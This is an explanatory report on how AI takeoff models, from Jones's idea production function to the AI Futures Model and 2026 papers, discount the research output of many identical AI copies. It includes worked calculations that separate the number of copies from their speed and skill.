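# How AI takeoff models count the work of many identical AI researchers

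## What takeoff models calculate and where parallel AI researchers enter

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical forecast of how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The people who build these models, mostly economists and AI forecasters, borrow their equations from the study of economic growth, which has long examined how much faster a technology advances when more people work on it. In takeoff models, the extra workers are copies of an AI program. A company that has trained one capable model can run a very large number of copies at once, and the forecaster has to convert that number into an amount of research. The conversion method accounts for a good part of the speed-up in the forecast.

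AI companies are planning for this possibility. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind find it plausible that automated research will produce more AI systems, and more efficient ones, which then automate more research. They infer that people might have very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

The forecasts usually start from full automation, the point at which AI systems can do every task in AI research and development (R&D), from choosing a question to testing the answer. The research organisation Forethought describes it as the point where AI systems could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). No company has reached it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026)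 cites Anthropic's own figures for the share of its R&D work that AI systems carried out by themselves, with people supervising only from a distance. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August.

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Software here means the model's design, the training algorithm, the data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools. Modelers study this case separately because software improvements can be used in further research almost at once, while new chips and data centers take years to build. In practice hardware would keep growing too, as Forethought points out, so the fixed-hardware case leaves out one source of speed. Chan and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires years of advances to happen in months or less. Self-sustaining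 acceleration is necessary for this but not sufficient.

### From one trained model to millions of researchers

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same machines can run a great many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that these machines could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. That assumes companies use efficiency gains to run more copies rather than to run each copy faster.

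Chan and colleagues get to a workforce by another route, which goes through tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Their estimate has three steps:

- OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running models to generate on the order of $10^{13}$ tokens per day.
- On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average $5 \times 10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as the number of tokens in one researcher-day, the work a human researcher does in one working day.
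- Dividing the first number by the second gives $10^{13} / (5 \times 10^5) = 2 \times 10^7$, or 20 million researchers.

They allow about a factor of ten in either direction on the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of $2 \times 10^6$ to $2 \times 10^8$. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. For a company with 5,000, this range would mean a workforce 400 to 40,000 times as large (own calculation).

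The estimate is rough, and the range covers only part of the uncertainty. The numerator takes in all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, so a company that went on serving customers would have less for research. The denominator rests on the assumption that AI systems with expert-level research ability will cost about as much to run as today's systems. That could easily fail at first. Forethought considers a case in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, and there ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. That shortfall is much bigger than a factor of ten, though it would shrink as software became more efficient. (The two sources also aren't independent: Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis, are among the 22 authors of the 2026 paper.)

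The 20 million is a quantity of work per day, which could come from 20 million copies at human speed or 2 million copies at ten times human speed. The estimate does not separately account for how many minds are at work or how much they differ.

### The idea production function

To get from a workforce to a rate of progress, modelers use an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort to the growth of a technology. Chan and colleagues write it as

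$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where:

- $A$ is the quality of AI software, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it improves. Ideally $A$ would cover both doing old tasks with less computing power and doing tasks that earlier systems couldn't do at all. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to weigh the two against each other.
- $E$ is effective research labor, the quantity of research work after adjusting for the number, speed and skill of the researchers.
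- β (beta) is idea difficulty: how strongly further progress slows as the technology advances and researchers use up the easier ideas.
- λ (lambda) is the stepping-on-toes exponent: the percentage rise in the rate of progress from 1% more research effort at one time. Below 1 it is a discount on parallel work, and some writers call it the parallelization penalty.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$. Growth rises with labor, $E$, by an amount that depends on λ, and falls as the technology, $A$, becomes more advanced, by an amount that depends on β. This version leaves out the computing power and data that research also needs.

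The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Jones was objecting to earlier growth models, which implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Paul Romer's 1990 model, for example, amounts to setting β to 0 and λ to 1, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. The historical record of industrialized economies didn't fit that prediction. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the equation the Jones law of motion and note that economists have since applied it to particular technologies such as computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

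Much of that later work follows *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found research effort rising and research productivity falling in nearly every area it examined. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year, but if β were 0 and λ were 1, it would have ended up growing 18 times faster. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021), a later survey, converts this into a β of about 0.2 for Moore's Law, and puts β for the whole US economy at about 3 if λ is 1.

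When growth holds steady while research effort rises, the two growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ is halved, β must be halved too to fit the same history. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ratio from data but still has to choose λ on other grounds. For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines a chosen λ of 0.4 with measured returns (the ratio of λ to β) of 1.25, which implies a β of 0.32 for software.

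Jones attributes a λ below 1 to duplicated work. Two teams may pursue the same result, or several firms may run the same program in a race for one patent, and the second discovery adds little to the first. Doubling the number of researchers at a given moment then less than doubles the rate of innovation. Chan and colleagues add that some valuable research is hard to split into pieces that people can do side by side. λ has to represent both effects in a single exponent. It can also mathematically exceed 1, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

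### When the feedback accelerates

$E$ depends on hiring when the researchers are human. After full automation it depends on $A$, because the software being improved is also the workforce. Chan and colleagues consider two cases. In one, every software improvement cuts the computing power needed to run an AI system, so if $A$ doubles, the same machines can run twice as many researchers. In the other, every improvement makes the systems more capable while their number stays the same, and Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to $A$. They call this assumption potentially questionable. It could underestimate the increase, since even a great many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

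Either way $E = kA$, where $k$ is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}(kA)^{\lambda} = k^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and the proportional growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When research is fully automated, growth in this model speeds up as the software improves if $\lambda - \beta$ is positive, continues at a constant rate if it is zero, and slows if it is negative. Economists write the condition for acceleration as $r > 1$, where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is a ratio that Erdil and colleagues trace to Bloom and colleagues under the name "returns to research effort".

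Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one again takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never exceeds 8 months, no matter how many doublings there are. Taken literally, that is infinite progress in finite time. In reality, $r$ has to fall below 1 at some point, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do.

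The toy model has no stepping on toes: two researchers write twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, two researchers would count as $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$, and the three papers for the second doubling would take 2.1 months. The third doubling would need 4.5 papers from four researchers who count as two, which would take 2.25 months. Because the doublings now take longer each time, the case that exploded fizzles, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. In the equation, β stays at about 0.58 while $r$ drops from 1.7 to 0.85 (own calculation).

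There is some reason to distrust these equations when they predict explosive growth. Jones works out a related case in which machines take over a growing share of research tasks and the stock of machines can grow. Growth explodes once the automated share reaches β, so if β is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks is enough. But he observes that computers, lasers and DNA sequencers have been automating research for about a century and US growth hasn't risen, which suggests that something is missing, although growth might have slowed without that automation. Chan and colleagues object that economists have checked these models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here. Neither point refutes the equations or supplies a better one.

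### A thousand new hires and a thousand copies

λ has a second effect, which comes before any feedback. At the moment of automation the workforce jumps, and the rate of progress jumps by the size of that increase raised to the power λ. A company with 2,000 human researchers that gained the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range, two million, would have a thousand times the research labor. The table shows what different exponents make of that (own calculation).

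| λ | Rate of progress, as a multiple of the old rate | Time for one year of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 23 days |
| 0.5 | 32 | 12 days |
| 0.75 | 178 | 2 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 hours |

These multiples show how sensitive the equation is to λ, but they would make poor forecasts because they assume that only labor limits research. Real experiments also need computing power, and training runs take months. Forethought's own rough estimate is much lower than any row. In it, the time for software efficiency to double falls from about six months to a month or two, a speed-up of three to six times. Still, moving λ from 0.4 to 0.75 changes the result elevenfold, and both values are below 1, so both already include a discount for parallel work.

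The discount in the equation applies to labor in general. People a company hires differ in education, past projects and habits of thought, whereas each new copy of a model has the same training and habits as the last. Random variation in output and different instructions will make two copies diverge somewhat, but given the same problem they may well try the same approach first and overlook the same mistake. However, copies might coordinate more easily than people do, which would reduce the discount.

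The equation has no separate term for any of this. A thousand new hires and a thousand copies of equal speed and skill count as the same $E$, and the same λ discounts both. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a λ that describes human research already accounts for workers who think alike. If it doesn't, the forecaster also has to decide how much further to discount the copies and where in the formula to do so.

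## How published models discount parallel researchers

Nearly all published takeoff models discount parallel research somewhere, but they apply the discount to different quantities. One puts an exponent on the whole research effort, another on coding labor alone, and another on labor and computing power combined. Notation also varies, and the same letter can stand for unrelated quantities in two papers. To find the discount, a reader can look for an exponent on the research input in the equation for the rate of software progress, then trace what goes into that input and where the AI copies appear in it.

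We can compare models by how much the rate of progress rises, in percent, when the number of copies rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. In the last section's one-line equation, this percentage is λ. It is usually lower in models with more parts, because copies supply only some of the input that the exponent λ applies to.

### Discounting before adding up

Most later models draw on Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson splits AI research into many tasks, which AI systems gradually take over. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of a later model, the research input depends on the share of tasks automated and the computing power for experiments and for running AI workers. A Jones-type growth equation then turns that input into better software.

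Davidson's discount is a parallelization penalty on research input. The model applies it to the input at each moment and only then adds the result to a running total, on which the quality of the software depends. The order matters. Suppose λ is 0.5, and compare three ways of spending 100 researcher-years (own calculation):

- 100 researchers for one year add $100^{0.5} \times 1 = 10$ to the total.
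- 10 researchers for ten years add $10^{0.5} \times 10 \approx 32$.
- One researcher for 100 years adds 100.

If the model instead added up the researcher-years first and then took the square root, all three would come to 10. An exponent on the running total gives the same result whether many researchers work briefly or one works for a long time. It describes ideas getting harder to find, which β represents.

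The discount-then-add version is the previous section's equation in another form. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) integrates that equation and finds that the rise in $A^{\beta}$ since the start is proportional to the running total of $R^{\lambda}$, where $R$ is research output. The exponent $\lambda$ therefore discounts the research output at each moment before it is added to the total.

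### Returns that already contain λ

In their Forethought analysis, the source of the toy model of AI researchers writing papers, Eth and Davidson mainly ask whether $r$, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Since $r$ is λ/β and crowding among researchers lowers λ, a measured $r$ already reflects any crowding. A forecaster who multiplies it by a λ below 1 counts the crowding twice.

The reason $r$ is measurable when λ isn't comes from a short piece of algebra, which Tadepalli sets out. Growth in the technology is $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, where δ is a constant. If that growth rate stays constant while research effort grows at the rate $g_R$, then the push from extra effort, $\lambda g_R$, has to equal the drag from harder ideas, $\beta g_A$. Rearranging gives

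$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Both growth rates on the right side of the equation can come from historical data. Tadepalli lists a range of 1 to 4 for Eth and Davidson, which comes from dividing doubling times in several software domains by the growth of research inputs. Any discount for parallel work in those figures reflects the people who wrote the software.

Epoch AI's *GATE* sets λ separately, at 0.4, alongside returns of 1.25. It models the whole economy, with an imaginary planner who decides how much to invest in chips and data centers and how much in hardware and software R&D. The planner buys research as an investment, so λ isn't applied to a number of AI researchers. AI workers appear elsewhere in the model, as "digital worker" equivalents that carry out automated tasks in the economy. An optional setting for R&D externalities makes the planner ignore some of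 the benefits of research to society, and so invest too little in it, but this is unrelated to the discount for duplicated work.

GATE's pair of numbers shows why the meaning of "returns" needs checking. In GATE, the 1.25 is λ/β. A model that discounts first and adds up afterwards might instead define returns as the number of software doublings per doubling of the running total, which is roughly $1/\beta$ once the total is large. If 1.25 had that meaning, $r$ would be $0.4 \times 1.25 = 0.5$, and the forecast would change from acceleration to fizzling out (own calculation).

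### Three-quarters, from the whole economy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) covers technology as a whole, not only AI software. It uses the Jones equation, with a λ of 3/4 and a β of 2.4, to estimate how much research effort it would take to get a century of technological progress in a decade.

Both values come from Bloom and colleagues' study of the US economy between 1930 and 2015, which estimates β at 3.1 with λ set to 1, and at 2.4 with λ set to 3/4. The 3/4 is an assumption in both works. MacAskill and Moorhouse call it conservative and cite some evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5.

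The discount accounts for researchers accidentally duplicating each other's work, which is the usual reason for including one. At a λ of 3/4, a hundred times the effort in a given year has the same effect as speeding research up about 30 times. An immediate tenfold rise in the rate of progress takes $10^{1/0.75} \approx 21.5$ times the effort.

The exponent applies to the total research effort of people and AI systems combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the AI part as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and in their baseline they assume this number grows in line with the population of AI researchers. They think this is reasonable but allow "room for disagreement". An adjustment for copies that think alike would naturally go in at this step, before the exponent, but the baseline has none.

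In one footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similarity among AI researchers that would make the discount smaller. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes in human research comes from falling average ability, because the most able people go into research first and expansion brings in weaker ones. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ should be closer to 1 for AI researchers, and that they may therefore have underestimated the speed of progress. This inference is based on equal ability and does not address copies having the same ideas.

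Another footnote, which credits the economist Phil Trammell for the point, replaces the power law with a logarithm, $g_A = \theta \ln S$, where $S$ is research effort. It sets the units so that 1% more effort still raises today's rate of progress by 0.75%, which means the two formulas give similar results for small increases in effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, a factor of about 13. The power law with the same starting exponent would raise it by a factor of about 178,000, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find (own calculation).

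### One exponent on labor and compute together

A model with experiments in it has to decide whether the discount covers them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put everything under the exponent:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which algorithms improve, $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is labor, and $F$ combines $K$ and $L$. Their φ (phi) is what other papers write as $1-\beta$. They call λ "a potential parallelization penalty" and require it to be at most 1, but don't assign it a value.

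Whitfill and Wu calculate labor as $L = H + AK_{\text{inf}}/c$, where $H$ is human labor, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the computing power for running AI systems, and $c$ is the computing power that one AI researcher needs. The fraction is the number of AI copies, each of which adds as much labor as one person. They list homogeneous labor as a simplifying assumption, and it applies to people as well as copies.

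How much an extra copy adds to progress depends on how easily labor can substitute for experiments. In the intermediate case, where $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, the exponent on labor is $(1-\gamma)\lambda$. With a λ of 0.75 and equal weights on the two inputs, the exponent is 0.375, half the value of λ alone (own calculation). If labor substitutes poorly for experiments, a fixed amount of compute caps $F$, and the condition for an explosion no longer depends on λ.

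Whitfill and Wu use changes in four AI companies' mix of compute and labor, as wages and compute prices moved, to estimate how easily one substitutes for the other. These data cannot be used to estimate λ. It affects how much progress a given $F$ produces, but not the cheapest way to get that $F$, so it cancels out of the regression.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden returned to the simpler equation in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Forethought, 2025). Like Eth and Davidson, they start from fully automated research. Tadepalli gives their central estimate of $r$ as 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on evidence from computer vision. An $r$ of 1.2 implies that progress accelerates, but estimating how quick and big the explosion would be also requires λ. In the basic equation, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda(1-1/r)}$.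 At an $r$ of 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 12% per doubling if λ is 1 and about 5% if λ is 0.4 (own calculation).

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has more parts than any of these, and its discount on parallel labor applies to less of the research process. The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

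1. **Labor on each coding task.** For task $i$, human labor and AI labor simply add: $G_i = L_i + \eta_i C_i$. $C_i$ is the computing power that runs AI coders on the task, and $\eta_i$ is how much labor a unit of it supplies. $\eta_i$ is zero until AI systems can do the task, and rises afterwards.
2. **Labor across tasks.** The model combines the tasks into total coding labor, $L_C = \left(\int_0^1 G_i^{\rho_c}\,di\right)^{1/\rho_c}$, with $\rho_c = -2$. At that value, plenty of labor on one task makes up only slightly for a shortage on another.
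3. **The discount.** Total coding labor becomes "serial" coding labor, $\tilde{L} = L_C^{\lambda}$, with λ at about 0.5. A hundred times the coding labor counts as ten times.
4. **Experiments.** Serial coding labor and experiment compute combine into experiment throughput, $X = \left(\alpha\tilde{C}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\tilde{L}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes the two slight complements: more of one raises the value of the other. Compute has its own discount, $\tilde{C} = C^{0.65}$.
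5. **Research taste.** Research effort is throughput times taste, $T \times X$.
6. **Progress.** Software efficiency $S$ improves at the rate $\dot{S} = S^{1-\beta}(T \times X)$. Research effort has no exponent here, or in other words an exponent of 1.

The number of copies therefore affects the rate of progress through coding, and three reductions shrink that effect. The first comes from the task structure. Suppose AI systems can do half of all coding tasks and a company has unlimited copies to do them. The human coders all move to the other half, where each task gets twice as much labor as before. Total coding labor rises to $(0.5 \times 2^{-2})^{-1/2} \approx 2.8$ times its old level, and the discount cuts this to about 1.7 (own calculation). Adding copies cannot raise it further until AI systems can do more kinds of task.

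Once AI systems can do all the coding, that limit disappears, but the other two reductions remain. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in coding labor at different values of λ, with experiment compute unchanged (own calculation). For illustration, labor and compute start at the same level and have equal weights.

| λ on coding labor | Serial coding labor | Experiment throughput |
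|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 13 times |

Removing the discount, by going from 0.5 to 1, roughly triples throughput, whereas the same change in the one-line equation would multiply progress by 32. The gain is smaller here mostly because experiment compute limits throughput. With these weights, throughput could never exceed about 88 times its starting level, however many coders there were. The developers are very unsure of the real limit, and their 90% interval for the rate of progress with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concludes that further coding automation matters "less and less" as the project runs short of experiment compute. It also acknowledges that the limit could be weaker than modeled, because the model leaves out the possibility that a company with vast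 amounts of labor could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

Taste, unlike coding labor, doesn't depend on the number of researchers. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile 3.7, and it assumes that AI taste improves as the systems become more capable. AI systems replace the people they outperform, and the company's taste, $T$, is the average over the researchers who remain, so ten copies with a taste of 3.7 give the same $T$ as ten million. Doubling $T$ doubles research effort, while doubling coding labor, in the example above, adds only about 19% (own calculation). The developers therefore expect a software intelligence explosion, if there is one, to come mainly from better taste.

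This structure avoids one way of overcounting identical copies, since it gives a million copies no better judgment than one. But researchers who share the same taste may all pick the same experiments and miss the same promising direction, and averaging their taste doesn't penalize this overlap. The model also has no term for human and AI judgment complementing each other. For coding, it applies the same penalty of 0.5 to people and copies, although one of the developers has agreed that ideally the two would have different penalties.

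The stated reason for the 0.5 is diminishing returns to adding labor in parallel. According to the announcement, only some of the model's parameters are based on empirical evidence, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### Two models from 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to avoid choosing a λ. They combine human researchers, experiment compute and automated researchers into an index of R&D effort, $R$, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles $R$. They point out that this assumption doesn't restrict the model, because nobody observes $R$ directly and any diminishing returns can go into the next step, from $R$ to progress. For that step they need only the "return to R&D", a ratio that equals λ/β when the exponents are constant. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs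 have both been roughly tripling each year.

Cunningham and colleagues count effective AI researchers as $N = KC^{\gamma}$, where $K$ is the computing power that runs the researchers and $C$ is how capable they are. $N$ is proportional to $K$, so the formula does not discount extra copies. They put γ, the exponent on capability, between 0.15 and 0.3 when $C$ is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. One more point on the index then raises $N$ by as much as 16% to 35% more copies would (own calculation).

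The effect of extra copies on $R$ depends on how much of the R&D budget goes to running AI researchers. If a company minimizes its costs, 1% more of an input raises $R$ by 1% times that input's share of the budget. If AI researchers took up 20% of the budget, doubling their number would raise $R$ by about 15% (own calculation). Nobody outside the companies knows the real share.

Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that all research inputs interact with the existing stock of algorithms in the same way, which lets them use historical data on human inputs to calibrate the effect of AI inputs. If copies of one model crowd each other more or less than people do, the historical ratio is wrong for them. The framework drops the usual assumption that the exponents are constant, so it would allow the discount to grow with the number of copies, but the calibration doesn't use this option.

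Tadepalli objects that earlier models measure research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible and splits research into tasks that complement each other. AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, and people can do all of them. The model combines the tasks and then applies λ to the research output to account for duplicated work among parallel researchers. λ can take any value above 0 and up to 1, but Tadepalli doesn't need to pick one because the conditions for an explosion depend on ratios that already include it. The ratio closest to Eth and Davidson's $r$ is 1.07.

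With complementary tasks, the value of an extra copy depends heavily on how much of research the copies can do. If there is ten times as much AI labor as human labor, and the elasticity of substitution between the outputs of different tasks is 0.61 (Tadepalli's baseline), 1% more copies adds about 0.19% to research output when AI systems can do half the tasks and about 0.89% when they can do 90% (own calculation). λ scales both figures down by the same proportion. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model still relies on the old assumption that quantity substitutes for quality within a task, so a thousand copies count as a thousand even if they all make the same mistake.

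### The models compared

None of the nine models has a term for copies that share ideas or errors. In the table, "inside $r$" means that the model's estimate is for the ratio λ/β, not λ alone.

| Model | What the discount applies to | Value | Stated reason or basis | Sameness of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model, 2023 | Research input at each moment, before adding it to a running total | Below 1 | Parallelization penalty | Not modelled |
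| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | All research effort, inside $r$ | $r$ from 1 to 4 | Software doubling times and input growth | Not modelled |
| *GATE* | Software R&D, which a planner buys | 0.4 | Chosen, alongside measured returns of 1.25 | Not modelled |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Total research effort, human and AI | 0.75 | Accidental duplication; value from Bloom and colleagues | Not modelled; equal ability cited as a reason for a higher λ |
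| Whitfill and Wu | Labor and experiment compute combined | At most 1 | "Potential" parallelization penalty | Not modelled; all labor is homogeneous |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | All research effort, inside $r$ | $r$ of 1.2, range 0.4 to 3.6 | Progress in computer vision | Not modelled |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Coding labor, after combining tasks | About 0.5 | Diminishing returns to parallel labor | Not modelled; taste is an average |
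| Cunningham and colleagues | All R&D effort, inside $r$ | $r$ of about 1 | Growth of algorithms and of research inputs | Not modelled |
| Tadepalli | Research output, after combining tasks | Above 0, at most 1; $r$ of 1.07 | Parallel effort duplicates itself | Not modelled |

The values in such a table don't all measure the same thing, even when they look fairly close. For a tenfold increase in labor, MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75 gives a factor of 5.6, and the AI Futures Model's 0.5 gives 3.2. But the 3.2 applies only to serial coding labor. When that labor is combined with a fixed amount of experiment compute, as in the equal-weights example above, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.7 (own calculation). Using the 0.5 in a one-line equation would therefore give a discount that the AI Futures developers never proposed.

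Confusing $r$ with λ is another easy mistake. Researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way only if λ is above 1, and an $r$ of 1.2 doesn't imply that. Whitfill and Wu leave the size of the discount open when they write "at most 1", so they aren't assuming there is none.

λ and β also have to come from the same estimate. Combining MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75 with the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for a λ of 1 gives a model that no longer fits the history behind it. With the number of researchers growing at 4% a year, it implies productivity growth of 0.97% a year, where the matched pair gives 1.25% (own calculation).

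Whitfill and Wu use γ for the weight on experiment compute, and Cunningham and colleagues use it for the exponent on capability. Later sections of this report use γ for a third quantity, the copy exponent, which applies only to the number of copies. No model in the table has a copy exponent.

Finally, the substitution parameters in models with many tasks describe how well one task substitutes for another. They don't account for sameness among researchers, although they can seem to. In these models, two identical copies working on different tasks complement each other, while two people with nothing in common who work on the same task are perfect substitutes.

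## Separating the number of copies from their speed and skill

The two reasons for discounting parallel research are that researchers may duplicate each other's work and that some projects are hard to divide. Both apply only when several researchers work at the same time. A single researcher who works twice as fast causes neither problem, because she still finishes one experiment before she plans the next.

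The one-line equation, $\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, discounts speed anyway if $E$ is just the amount of work done per day. To see why this is a mistake, suppose $n$ researchers work at human speed, so that software improves at the rate $A^{1-\beta}n^{\lambda}$. Now run the whole company $s$ times faster, experiments included. Events happen in the same order and the teams duplicate the same share of each other's work, but a year of progress takes only $1/s$ of a year. So the rate must be

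$$\frac{dA}{dt} = s\,A^{1-\beta}\,n^{\lambda}$$

with speed outside the exponent (own calculation). Putting it inside, as $E = sn$, would mean that at a λ of 0.4 a company running at double speed made progress only 1.3 times as fast.

The condition that experiments also speed up is a demanding one, because faster researchers don't make chips faster. A real company would therefore gain less than $s$. This shortfall comes from limited experiment compute, and a model should account for it there. Lowering λ to cover it would also understate what extra copies contribute, even though duplication doesn't cause the shortfall.

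### Thirty copies per employee, each thirty times faster

In one scenario from interviews about automated research, a company has 30 AI copies for every employee, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Together the copies do 900 times the work of the human staff. Applying an exponent of 0.4 to the whole 900 gives $900^{0.4} \approx 15$. Applying it only to the number of copies gives $30^{0.4} \times 30 \approx 117$, nearly eight times as much. A forecaster who applied one exponent to the whole 900 would have to raise it from 0.4 to 0.7 to get 117 (own calculation).

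Most published models measure AI labor in human equivalents and apply the exponent λ to the total, so readers have to separate the number of copies, their speed and their skill themselves. λ should discount only the number of copies running at the same time. Speed is how much sooner one copy finishes a task than a person would, measured in calendar time, including nights and weekends. Skill is whatever the company would still gain from its AI researchers if they matched its employees in number and speed.

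Chan and colleagues, for example, got their estimate of 20 million researchers by dividing $10^{13}$ tokens per day by $5 \times 10^5$ tokens per researcher-day. If each copy generates 100 tokens per second around the clock, or 8.64 million a day, then about 1.2 million copies are running, and each does the work of 17 people. At a λ of 0.4, this workforce makes progress about 5.5 times as fast as 20 million copies at human speed would (own calculation). Token counts don't measure skill, which needs a separate estimate.

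### The objection to Davidson's model

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) argued that the compute-centric model overestimated the gains from parallel research. The model's default exponent was 0.7, and Kannegieter estimated that a lower one could delay full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the model's best-guess settings.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter asked what the exponent was supposed to represent, since its name and description suggested a penalty on parallel work but the mathematics applied it to all R&D. The commenter gave the example of an AI system that automates coding. If coding takes up half of the research cycle, the same number of researchers would then work twice as fast. The commenter argued that the penalty shouldn't apply here because no parallel work has been added, yet with an exponent of 0.7 the doubling would count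 as only $2^{0.7} \approx 1.6$.

Kannegieter answered a similar comment about giving every researcher a powerful assistant. He said assistants wouldn't stop researchers from chasing the same goals as their counterparts at other firms, and might speed up progress without changing the penalty. This is compatible with the objection, because two rival firms that both work twice as fast still duplicate each other's work but finish it in half the time.

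Davidson made the related point, in his response to the review, that a company can run fewer copies at higher speed, and that it gains more by doing so when the parallelization penalty is harsher. A workforce that is ten times faster makes progress twice as fast as one that is ten times larger if λ is 0.7, and about eight times as fast if λ is 0.1 (own calculation). Davidson thought a large penalty would therefore increase the boost to progress at the moment AI systems can do all the research, which seems too strong. In the equation above, the boost is $n^{\lambda}s$, with $n$ now the number of copies per employee, and it shrinks as λ falls whenever the copies outnumber the people they replace. Davidson's conclusion holds only if the company runs fewer copies than it had employees.

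### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, presents a thought experiment that varies number, speed and skill together. It describes three AI companies that use the same total amount of computation, equal to running one Nvidia H100 AI chip for 10 million years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
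|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Frontier AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp does in its week. If the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, full automation should speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold. His best guess is about 20 times.

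The argument is that someone who expects SlowCorp to be crippled, but doesn't expect AutomatedCorp to be much faster than NormalCorp, has to explain why the returns to better labor stop at roughly the level human researchers happen to be at. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us.

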